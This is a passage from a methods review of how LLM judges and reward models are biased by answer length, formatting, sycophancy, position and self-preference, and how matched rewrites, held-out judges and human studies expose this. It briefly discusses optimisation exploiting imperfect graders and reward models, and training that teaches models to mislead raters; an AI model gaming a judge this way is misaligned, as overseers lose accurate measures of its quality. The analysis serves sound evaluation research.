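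Comparisons at equal length have a subtler problem. Suppose we compare only the answers of about 2,000 characters from a terse model and a wordy one. The terse model's answers reach that length only when they have a lot of content, while the wordy model's reach it through padding, so the comparison sets the terse model's fullest answers against the wordy model's ordinary ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge a version of this problem. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better, and their regression has no term for it.

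*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) has some of the most useful evidence on how much this matters. It uses three sets of GPT-4 answers to the AlpacaEval questions, written to be concise, detailed or of higher quality. People and an LLM judge compared each set with the benchmark's usual reference answers, then with references similar in length to the answers.

| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Concise | Detailed | Higher quality |
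|---|---|---|---|
| People, usual references | 10.8 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| Judge, raw | 16.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| People, references of similar length | 29.6 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Judge, references of similar length | 28.4 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

The raw win rate was within about 5 points of the human one each time, while the length-controlled rate was off by up to 24. But the length-controlled rate is meant to estimate something else, so it is fairer to compare it with the human win rate against references of similar length. By that standard, its largest error was 9.5 points, for the higher-quality answers. People preferred those answers 66.7% of the time against the usual references and 58.9% against the similar-length ones, so about half of their lead remained, but the length-controlled rate showed no lead. The "half" is approximate because the similar-length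 references are different texts and may be better or worse in other ways. Still, the result clearly gives some support to the objection that the regression can erase a real improvement.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make the same objection to corrections applied in training. They argue that a request like "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a longer answer than a narrow factual question does. On WebGPT, two standard corrections lowered a reward model's accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%. On "length-sensitive" data, the model's failure rate rose from 19% to 44% and 45%.

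The second result is weaker evidence against the correction than it appears. Bu and colleagues sorted the data by the relative length of the preferred and rejected answers. If "length-sensitive" means that people chose the longer answer, any reward model that stops favouring longer answers will do worse on those pairs, whether or not the prompts needed long answers. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, but the annotators may have had a length bias too, in which case a corrected model would lose accuracy because it no longer reproduced that bias.

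### Matched pairs

Regression can only use the answers the models happened to write, and in those answers content and length tend to change together, as Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) point out in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. A more direct test is to rewrite one answer so that only its length changes and compare the scores, though it is difficult to change the length without changing anything else.

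Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that language models asked to change one attribute of a text also change others, such as spelling and tone. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length on a short answer, GPT-4o first writes a longer version and then shortens that version again. The estimate is

reward(longer rewrite) − reward(shortened version of that rewrite)

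and the original plays no further part. Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so its habits affect both rewards and cancel out.

To check this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with no real effect on the reward, and used whether a film review starts with a vowel. They misspelled words in the reviews that started with one. In one example, the misspelled review got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which was supposed to change only the opening, also fixed the spelling and got −5.6. Comparing those two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again but kept the correct spelling, and also got −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites' rewards was zero. Across the dataset, the error from using a single rewrite grew as they added more misspellings, while the error from comparing two rewrites stayed close to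 zero.

Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that reported length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of such comparisons. The models they tested included FsfairX, which Shinoda's team later used, and a model built to remove biases from FsfairX, including length bias. The double rewrite suggests that this second model improved less on length than it had seemed to, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

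The method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same unintended changes in both directions. This is doubtful for length, since lengthening a text tends to add detail and shortening it tends to remove some. But that would usually exaggerate the effect of length, so it's unlikely to explain why the effects were small.

Even a perfect pair shows only that an evaluator responds to a feature. To call the response a bias, we also need to know how people respond to the same pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to create pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

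The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1%. The higher rate for structure doesn't necessarily mean a worse bias, because people liked lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Sycophancy was a clearer problem for the LLM judges, which chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

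Overall, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. That number overstates bias because, when a pair divides people evenly, the majority vote of three people is nearly random, and even an unbiased judge would often disagree with it. On the sycophancy pairs, for example, the reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did but still disagreed with them roughly 40% of the time. A better measure is the gap between how often models and people chose the altered version, which averaged 20.5 points for the reward models.

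The verbose pairs also show how hard it is to hold content constant. In one pair, the original says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version also mentions jogging and cycling, a daily duration, resistance training and cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer the verbose version for this added information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the altered version was always labeled worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had scored lists higher about as often as people preferred them, so the retraining created a bias where there had been none. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes may be due to chance.

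Kim and colleagues add a second kind of pair, in which the two answers have similar lengths but different content. The pairs are meant for training reward models, but they would also make a good test of evaluators. An evaluator that chose at random would show no length bias, and only the pairs with different content would reveal that it was choosing at random.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, ran a similar test on a whole benchmark. They took one model's answers to Arena-Hard, altered all of them in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible without removing factual claims lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge may have failed to detect the factual errors rather than given them little weight, but the effect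 on a comparison of methods is much the same. A method that made answers more accurate but much terser could easily score worse on this benchmark.

Collecting existing pairs in which style and preference conflict takes less work than rewriting answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. An evaluator that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish a repaired evaluator from an overcorrected one. *BiasReducer* also uses only the part of RM-Bench in which the better answer has the plainer style. For FsfairX with the length penalty, that part would show the gain that Shinoda and colleagues reported but omit the loss on pairs in which the better answer was more elaborate.

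### Negative controls

A negative control is a test case whose correct result is known in advance, usually no effect. For a judge, the obvious choice is an uninformative answer, such as one that ignores the prompt, which should lose almost every comparison. Some automatic benchmarks have failed this kind of check, including an early version of the correction by Dubois and colleagues.

Passing this test is little evidence that a judge can make finer distinctions, because any judge that can tell whether an answer is relevant should pass. Failing is more informative, since the quality of the uninformative answers can't explain the points they received. Researchers could also vary the length of these answers. A long one is no better than a short one, so any extra points for length would be undeserved. However, the judge might treat length differently in good answers.

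### Judge scores and checkable results

If a method really improves a model, the improvement should often appear in tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to look for it. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 data points in all, into three scores, for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B models on three instruction datasets and measured each one before and after a further stage of DPO:

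| Instruction dataset | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judged score rose in all three cases and more than doubled in two, while knowledge fell in all three. Instruction following changed by less than the margin of error of about 3.5 points in each case. Safety rose a little in two cases and by 5 points with Magpie, which also had the largest gain on Arena-Hard, so not all of the improvement was cosmetic.

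Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness, as well as the answer overall. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They infer that style drives the overall score, but the same judge gave both scores and may have rated style highly in answers it already preferred. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the answers directly.

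Public leaderboards show a similar split. Among eight leading models, scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, but 0.81 with Chatbot Arena. These figures are imprecise with only eight models, but they fit the idea that judges follow voters' preferences more closely than they follow correctness.

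A judged gain can still be real. Preference training is not meant to teach a model new facts, and a clearer or better organised explanation is an improvement that all three SOS-Bench scores might miss. But the results do undermine the practice of citing a higher win rate as evidence of better knowledge, safety or instruction following.

Tests with known correct answers can also show what a judge relies on. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of pairs with a wrong but more informative answer to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. By a rough calculation, the judges were right about 90% of the time when the more informative answer was correct and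 10% to 15% of the time when it was wrong. Most of their apparent skill came from how often the more informative answer was correct in the original pairs. A judge validated on ordinary answers could fail in the same way once training has taught a model to sound informative.

### Agreement with Arena rankings has fallen

The main evidence for the length-controlled win rate was its 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena. In November 2025, Liu, Liu and Cohan repeated this kind of comparison in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, using 23 models and an Arena ranking from April 2025. Every alignment benchmark they tested agreed less with the Arena than it had when the benchmark was released, and AlpacaEval had one of the largest drops.

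| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Style-controlled ranking | Ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 |

Length control no longer improved the agreement, even with an Arena ranking adjusted for style. The length-controlled score put Gemma 2 27B slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the Arena ranked Gemma 58th and Claude 18th. The raw score put them in the same order as the Arena. But the difference between 0.761 and 0.746 is negligible for 23 models, and when Liu and colleagues averaged each benchmark's ranking with IFEval's, the length-controlled version did better, at 0.925 against 0.891. A correlation from 2024 is therefore a poor reason to trust either version of AlpacaEval now, and these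 figures don't establish which one is more accurate.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer models are stronger and therefore harder to rank. Developers may also have learned to score well on AlpacaEval specifically, which would weaken its link with human votes. IFEval, which uses no judge, matched the style-controlled ranking at least as well as any of the judged benchmarks.

AlignEval, proposed by Liu and colleagues, tests how well a model judges answers instead of judging the answers it writes. It gives the model 2,671 pairs of existing answers and measures how often it agrees with a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about which is better. This works because models that judge well also tend to write well. Scores based on Claude's labels had a correlation of 0.885 with the style-controlled Arena ranking, and 0.946 when averaged with IFEval scores. A model can't raise its AlignEval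 score by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. But Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise it by training the model as a judge, without improving the answers it writes.

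## Held-out judges

Having a different judge grade the same answers is quicker than testing the original judge for one bias at a time, and it can reveal biases that nobody thought to test for. If a method's gain came from a quirk of the original judge, the gain should shrink under a judge without that quirk.

The equation for a measured gain shows how much a change of judge can reveal. When two judges grade the same answers, the gain in quality cancels out of the comparison. Leaving out noise,

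gain under judge 1 − gain under judge 2 = change in feature × (sensitivity of judge 1 − sensitivity of judge 2)

In an invented example, a method adds 100 tokens to each answer and raises quality by 1 point. Because of the extra tokens, judge 1 scores the answers 4 points too high and judge 2 scores them 1 point too high, so the measured gains are 5 and 2. Comparing these gains reveals 3 points of artifact, but not the 1 point that both judges add.

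A new judge helps only with biases that differ between judges. Length is one of them, since Llama and Claude had opposite length biases in Soumik's tests. But all five judges had a style bias, between 0.10 and 0.76, and mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose. Replacing Llama with Claude could expose a gain that came from padding, but a gain from extra headings and bullet points might well remain.

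Real gains can also shrink under a second judge. Suppose the second judge guesses at random on 40% of the comparisons and otherwise agrees with the first. A true win rate of 60% then becomes 56%. This noise shrinks every method's lead in the same proportion, whereas an artifact should shrink most for the methods that changed the relevant feature. Researchers can check for this difference by having the new judge grade several methods, plus a comparison whose result nobody doubts, such as a large model against a tiny one. If the new judge can't tell those two models apart, its failure to confirm a subtler gain is weak evidence against that gain.

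### What makes a judge held out

A held-out judge plays no part in training, data generation, tuning or model selection for the methods compared. A judge that labels the preference pairs is obviously not held out, but one used for tuning is easy to overlook. A researcher who trains with ten penalty strengths and keeps the one with the best AlpacaEval score has fitted the method to AlpacaEval's judge, even though the judge's verdicts never entered the training data. The reported score should then come from a different judge.

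*Preference Leakage* found that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or a related model, and describes this bias as harder to detect than those already known. One likely reason is that a model's name doesn't show where its training data came from. If a small Llama model is trained on GPT-4's answers and GPT-4 then grades it, the results table lists a Llama model and an OpenAI judge, which look independent.

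Judges from the same family probably share training data and reflect some of their developer's ideas about what makes a good answer. Judges from different families may share data too, since developers often train on outputs from other companies' models and rarely publish a full list of their training data. Using the same instructions can also give different judges the same preference. Arena-Hard's standard prompt lists concision as a criterion, so a new judge given that prompt will still reward brevity.

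### Gold reward models

Researchers used the same logic before LLM judges were common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training optimises hard against an imperfect reward model. Having people grade every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

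The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When the language model simply wrote n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have drifted from the starting model's. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of drift, and β is how fast that gain erodes. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, reached higher peaks.

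A comparison of alignment methods can borrow this design by tuning each method against one reward model and reporting another's score. Because the proxies learn from the gold model, the design detects errors they add but misses errors they inherit. For example, if the gold model gives longer answers higher scores because of their length, the proxies learn to do the same, and length counts as quality in the experiment.

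Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, improved an agent that writes cited reports. They rewrote its prompts and left its weights unchanged. A language model read the agent's attempts and grades, then proposed better prompts. Lumer and colleagues ran this search against four versions of the grader, then scored all the resulting prompts with one fixed grader on 120 tasks about new topics.

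| Grader used during the search | Gain in the search | Gain under the fixed grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scale, feedback on each criterion | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Three-level scale, feedback on each criterion | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Fine scale, each answer graded three times | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| Fine scale, one overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

Lumer and colleagues interpret the larger differences in the second and fourth rows as a sign that the search exploited weak graders, but the evidence for this is weak. The top row uses the fixed grader, so its difference of 0.043 must come from the new tasks and from choosing the best of several prompts on only 24 old tasks. That leaves at most about 0.03 in the other rows for exploitation to explain. Each row averages two runs, and the spread between runs was 0.018 to 0.079.

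### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is the quirk people most often hope to remove by changing judges. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them. For example, if voters chose a model's answer 40% of the time, that model would choose it 68% of the time as a judge.

Self-preference is hard to measure without comparing against people, because a strong model may pick its own answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that one common measure correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability, so it mostly measured quality. They instead held the answers fixed and compared judges. If Llama's answers win 60% of the time with a Llama judge and 54% with judges from other families, the lift is 6 points, however good the answers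 are. Across 9,312 judgments by older open models from four families, every family showed a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Much of this lift was associated with likelihood, the probability the judge assigns to the text. Including likelihood in the analysis reduced the effect by 61%, which Awuni and colleagues treat as a description, not proof of a cause. If likelihood is the cause, any training method that makes answers more predictable to the judge would also benefit, even if the answers come from outside the judge's model family.

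Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, used separate "gold" judgments as a proxy for each answer's actual quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer, but might have chosen the same wrong answer from any other model. They therefore compare how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. They estimate that accounting for this confound could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. This matters when choosing a second judge, because one from another model family may not favor the first judge's writing but may be just as unable to solve the problem.

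Judges show only slight self-preference in some tests. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

A lift of 3 to 8 points is as large as many published improvements, but it won't necessarily distort a comparison of methods. If two methods start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, a judge related to that model should favour both about equally. The risk is greater when one method was trained on feedback from models related to the judge and the other on feedback from people.

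### A preregistered change of judges

Han and Kim tested whether a conclusion deserves more trust once a judge from another company has confirmed it. They fixed the hypotheses, the judges' instructions and most of the analysis before requesting the main verdicts. Their 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena covered nine systems in 33 pairings, and each came with one user's vote for one of the two answers. Five judges read every comparison in both orders. If a judge chose different systems in the two orders, its verdict counted as a tie.

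| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | Rank correlation with voters | Clear conclusions that matched voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

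Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ. Nine systems form 36 possible pairs, and a τ of 0.89 means a judge ordered 2 of them differently from the voters, compared with 6 at 0.67 and 15 at 0.17. The last column covers the 23 pairings in which voters had a statistically clear preference.

Han and Kim predicted low agreement on single votes but a median rank correlation above 0.8, because other studies had found that errors on individual comparisons largely average out. The median correlation was 0.67. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one, possibly because they give more weight to correctness, though the study did not test this.

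The test of confirmation used the three low-cost judges, one from each company. On average, 80% of a single judge's clear conclusions matched the voters, compared with 90% of the conclusions on which two judges agreed. The improvement came from one judge, Luna, which was right on only 7 of its 14 conclusions alone but on 7 of 8 when either of the others agreed with it. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 pairings and made the same mistake on the remaining one, so checking one against the other added nothing.

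Confirmation therefore guarded against a bad judge but also discarded many correct conclusions. A researcher who started with Haiku and required Luna's agreement would have gone from 22 correct conclusions to 7, with one wrong conclusion in each case. Without human votes, the researcher could not have known which judge was the problem. The result also depends heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim disclose that they had planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing some results.

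More verdicts from the same judge would not have helped much, because larger samples reduce noise but not bias, and they make a biased result look more certain. Haiku and Flash-Lite were already less noisy than the voters. They settled on the voters' conclusion in 22 of the 23 pairings with only 25 verdicts each, whereas human votes needed samples of 50 or more in 8 pairings. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on the voters' conclusion at any sample size tested in 6, 8 and 16 pairings, respectively.

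A judge from a different company was not always more neutral either. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 points higher than voters did. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored them 25 points higher, and Haiku, an Anthropic model, scored them 10 points lower. Replacing Opus with Luna to avoid favouring Claude would have more than doubled the bias, at least relative to Arena's voters.

### When judges are wrong together

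A second judge is most useful if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. The three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the 2,351 comparisons where none of them returned a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The voters may account for much of this overlap, so it does not by itself show that the judges share a large bias.

Each comparison has a single vote, and some users pick the answer that most readers would consider worse. When that happens, every competent judge disagrees with the vote at once. In an invented case, three judges each choose the answer that most readers prefer 85% of the time, with independent errors, and the voter does so 75% of the time. Each judge then disagrees with the voter in 32.5% of comparisons. Cubing that gives 3.4%, the rate expected under independence. But all three actually disagree with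 the voter in

0.75 × 0.15³ + 0.25 × 0.85³ = 15.6%

of comparisons. These figures are almost the same as the real ones, and the judges in the example share no bias at all.

Han and Kim give two reasons to think voter noise matters. Across whole pairings, where the noise in single votes averages out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. They also jointly disagreed with individual voters less often when voters' overall preference was stronger.

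Still, noise is probably not the whole explanation. The example assumes that all three judges are equally accurate, but Luna agreed with voters far less than the others did, and a weak third judge should eliminate many of the shared disagreements. More directly, all five judges scored the Mistral and Alibaba systems 3 to 19 points lower than voters did. These gaps are averages over hundreds of comparisons, so random votes can't easily explain them. Either the judges share a bias against these systems or the voters overrate them, and switching among the five judges would not show which.

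Larger panels have the same problem. Han and Kim summarise Arena's analysis, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. They also cite Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found strongly correlated errors on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The best single judge there did at least as well as the panel. If n judges are equally noisy and any two have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

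n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is two.

The choice of panel members also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families. A majority vote can also do worse than the panel's best judge. Han and Kim's five-judge majority had a rank correlation of 0.78, below the 0.89 that Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached alone.

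### No judge is best everywhere

Choosing a judge for its good record on one benchmark is not a reliable way to avoid one like Luna, because the judge may rank much lower on another benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judges by κ on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved by at least four places from one to another. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

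Some of these changes in rank are trivial. All 21 judges had a κ between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, their scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and a score near the bottom of that range is a serious failing.

Llama 3.3 70B's reliability as a judge also depends heavily on the task. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 judges a reference answer and asked whether another answer matched it. Llama's κ with human annotators was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 between the annotators themselves. On JudgeBench, where a judge must work out for itself which answer is right, Llama's κ was 0.28. It may be an adequate held-out judge for checking facts against a source but a poor one for mathematics.

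*Judge's Verdict* also warns that a judge can correlate highly with human ratings and still be consistently too harsh or too lenient. This matters less when comparing methods, because a judge that takes 0.3 points off every answer lowers both methods' scores equally. Harshness does more harm when it depends on some feature of the answer, such as length.

A judge can also be repeatable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun, but both had a strong position bias. Qwen's was 0.19, meaning it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers were swapped. A judge choosing at random would reverse about 50%, so position must have driven many of these verdicts. A second judge should see each pair in both orders,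 because otherwise its position bias may be mistaken for disagreement with the first judge.

### Published gains under a second judge

Some conclusions hold up well when a different judge does the grading. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes to make it emphasise a chosen value, such as social justice. The directions for different values overlap, so steering towards one also steers towards others. To correct for this, the paper multiplies the requested emphasis by the inverse of a matrix of these overlaps.

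The main measure, net effect, was how often the judge rated an answer as emphasizing the target value more than an unsteered answer did, minus the same rate for the other values. With DeepSeek as the judge, the correction raised the best method's net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%. When GPT-4o re-judged all nine methods, it scored the corrected method at 15.25%, while the original judge's score in that comparison was 15.42%. The correction also produced a gain with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Agreement between judges was much weaker on individual comparisons (κ = 0.39). This is consistent with their similar overall scores, because unrelated errors on single items tend to cancel over hundreds of comparisons.

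The subtraction makes this result more convincing. If the judges simply scored steered answers higher on every value, the net effect would be about zero. However, both judges may respond to vocabulary, so either could rate an answer as emphasising social justice because it mentions "vulnerable communities" in passing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may share biases in how they perceive emphasis.

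The second judge in Lumer and colleagues' study provides much weaker support. Their agent, prompt optimiser and original judges were all OpenAI models. The best prompts raised the reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the results on 12 of these tasks and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the OpenAI judges. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not depend on the judges' model family.

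Twelve tasks are too few for that, because the spread of results in the main test implies a standard error of about 0.09 for a 12-task average, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. But a small check against a human gives some support to the paper's conclusion. One author labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. Claude matched the author's labels as often as the OpenAI judge did on whether a source supported a claim, and more often on whether it was relevant. Where the two model families differed, the OpenAI judges were more lenient. A larger gain under a stricter and apparently more accurate judge is at least the right kind of evidence, and re-grading all 500 tasks would settle the question.

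### How many human labels a judge can save

None of these comparisons between judges measures the bias they share, which takes some human labels or checkable answers. Researchers can combine a few such labels with many verdicts:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers

The second term removes the judge's average bias, but its noise depends on how many answers people have labelled. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, the best-weighted version of this correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction r², compared with using no judge.

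Han and Kim connect their results to a limit on this saving proved by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2025). If a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, correcting its bias can't save more than half of the labels. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge misjudges 10% of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and also rejects an equal number of right ones. Then r² is 0.44, and the judge saves 44% of the labels. Any other mix of mistakes saves less. As the system and the judge both improve, the best-case saving approaches one half.

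Agreement with single Arena votes is much lower. If we treat Flash-Lite's κ of 0.30 as a rough correlation, even an unlimited supply of its verdicts would reduce the number of human votes needed by only about 9%. Yet 25 of its verdicts were enough to match the voters' conclusion on 22 of 23 pairings, because its bias happened to be small. Han and Kim knew this only because they had the votes. They suggest using a small set of human labels to choose a judge that suits the task, which is likely to help more than collecting further verdicts from an unchecked judge.

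### What agreement and disagreement each license

When two judges agree, a researcher can rule out explanations that depend on a bias only one of them has. Agreement rules out more when the judges differ more, but coming from different companies is only weak evidence that they differ. Agreement also doesn't prove quality, since every available judge may share a bias toward formatting.

When two judges disagree, at least one of them departs from the target or the difference is due to chance. The disagreement does not show which judge is wrong, so a gain that disappears under a second judge is unconfirmed, not refuted. A clear reversal under the second judge is stronger evidence of bias than a smaller gain, because random errors pull a win rate towards 50% and can push it past 50% only by chance.

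When a judge has a known bias, a second judge is more useful if it has the opposite bias. Suppose a length correction gains 1 point under a judge that over-rewards long answers and 6 points under one that over-rewards short answers. If length is the only feature that matters and noise is small, the real gain must lie between 1 and 6 points, even though the exact size of either bias is unknown. Two judges that both over-reward short answers could agree on 6 points, but their agreement wouldn't set a lower limit on the real gain.

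## Human studies

If every available judge over-rewards headings and bullet points, a method that adds them will win under all of the judges, and switching judges won't show why. A human study can help by comparing the gain measured by human raters with the gain measured by a judge, but like a comparison of two judges, it reveals only bias that they don't share. If the target is what people prefer, people have no bias by definition, so the difference between the two gains is the artifact, apart from noise. People can be biased when the target is accuracy, and the comparison then misses any bias they share with the judge.

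People share some of the biases of LLM judges but not others. In the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people liked lists nearly as much as the models did, but chose sycophantic answers far less often than the LLM judges. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues) reports an even clearer difference for social conversations between several speakers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash barely agreed with people beyond chance (κ of 0.11 to 0.17), and preferred lines that sounded like an AI assistant over natural dialogue. A method could therefore raise its score from such judges by making every character talk like a chatbot, and a human study should reveal this.

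### Designing the comparison

Raters should not know which method produced which answer, and the two answers should appear in random order, because people have position biases just as LLM judges do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

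People should also grade the same answers as the judge, under the same instructions, because otherwise a disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving annotators the judge's comparison question. As a further precaution, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) never showed a rater the same question twice, because a second attempt is easier than the first.

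Small gains need a surprisingly large number of comparisons. To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, a study needs roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.95 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 780.

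| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

With about 385 comparisons, an observed win rate of 55% would just reach significance, but a study of that size would miss a true win rate of 55% about half the time. Careless voting increases the number of comparisons needed. If a quarter of the votes are random, a true win rate of 55% is measured as 53.75% on average, and the study needs about 1,390 comparisons to detect it 80% of the time.

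The formula assumes that each vote is on a different prompt. Votes on the same pair of answers tend to agree, so they add less information. If five people vote on each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.4, then 780 votes on 156 pairs give only about as much information as 300 independent votes. To estimate a win rate, it's better to spread the votes over more prompts and use several raters only on a subset, to measure how well they agree.

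Human studies are not very expensive compared with model training. At three minutes per comparison and the $21 an hour that Bell and colleagues paid, 780 comparisons cost about $820 in wages. Specialist raters would cost more.

### The same judge against two panels

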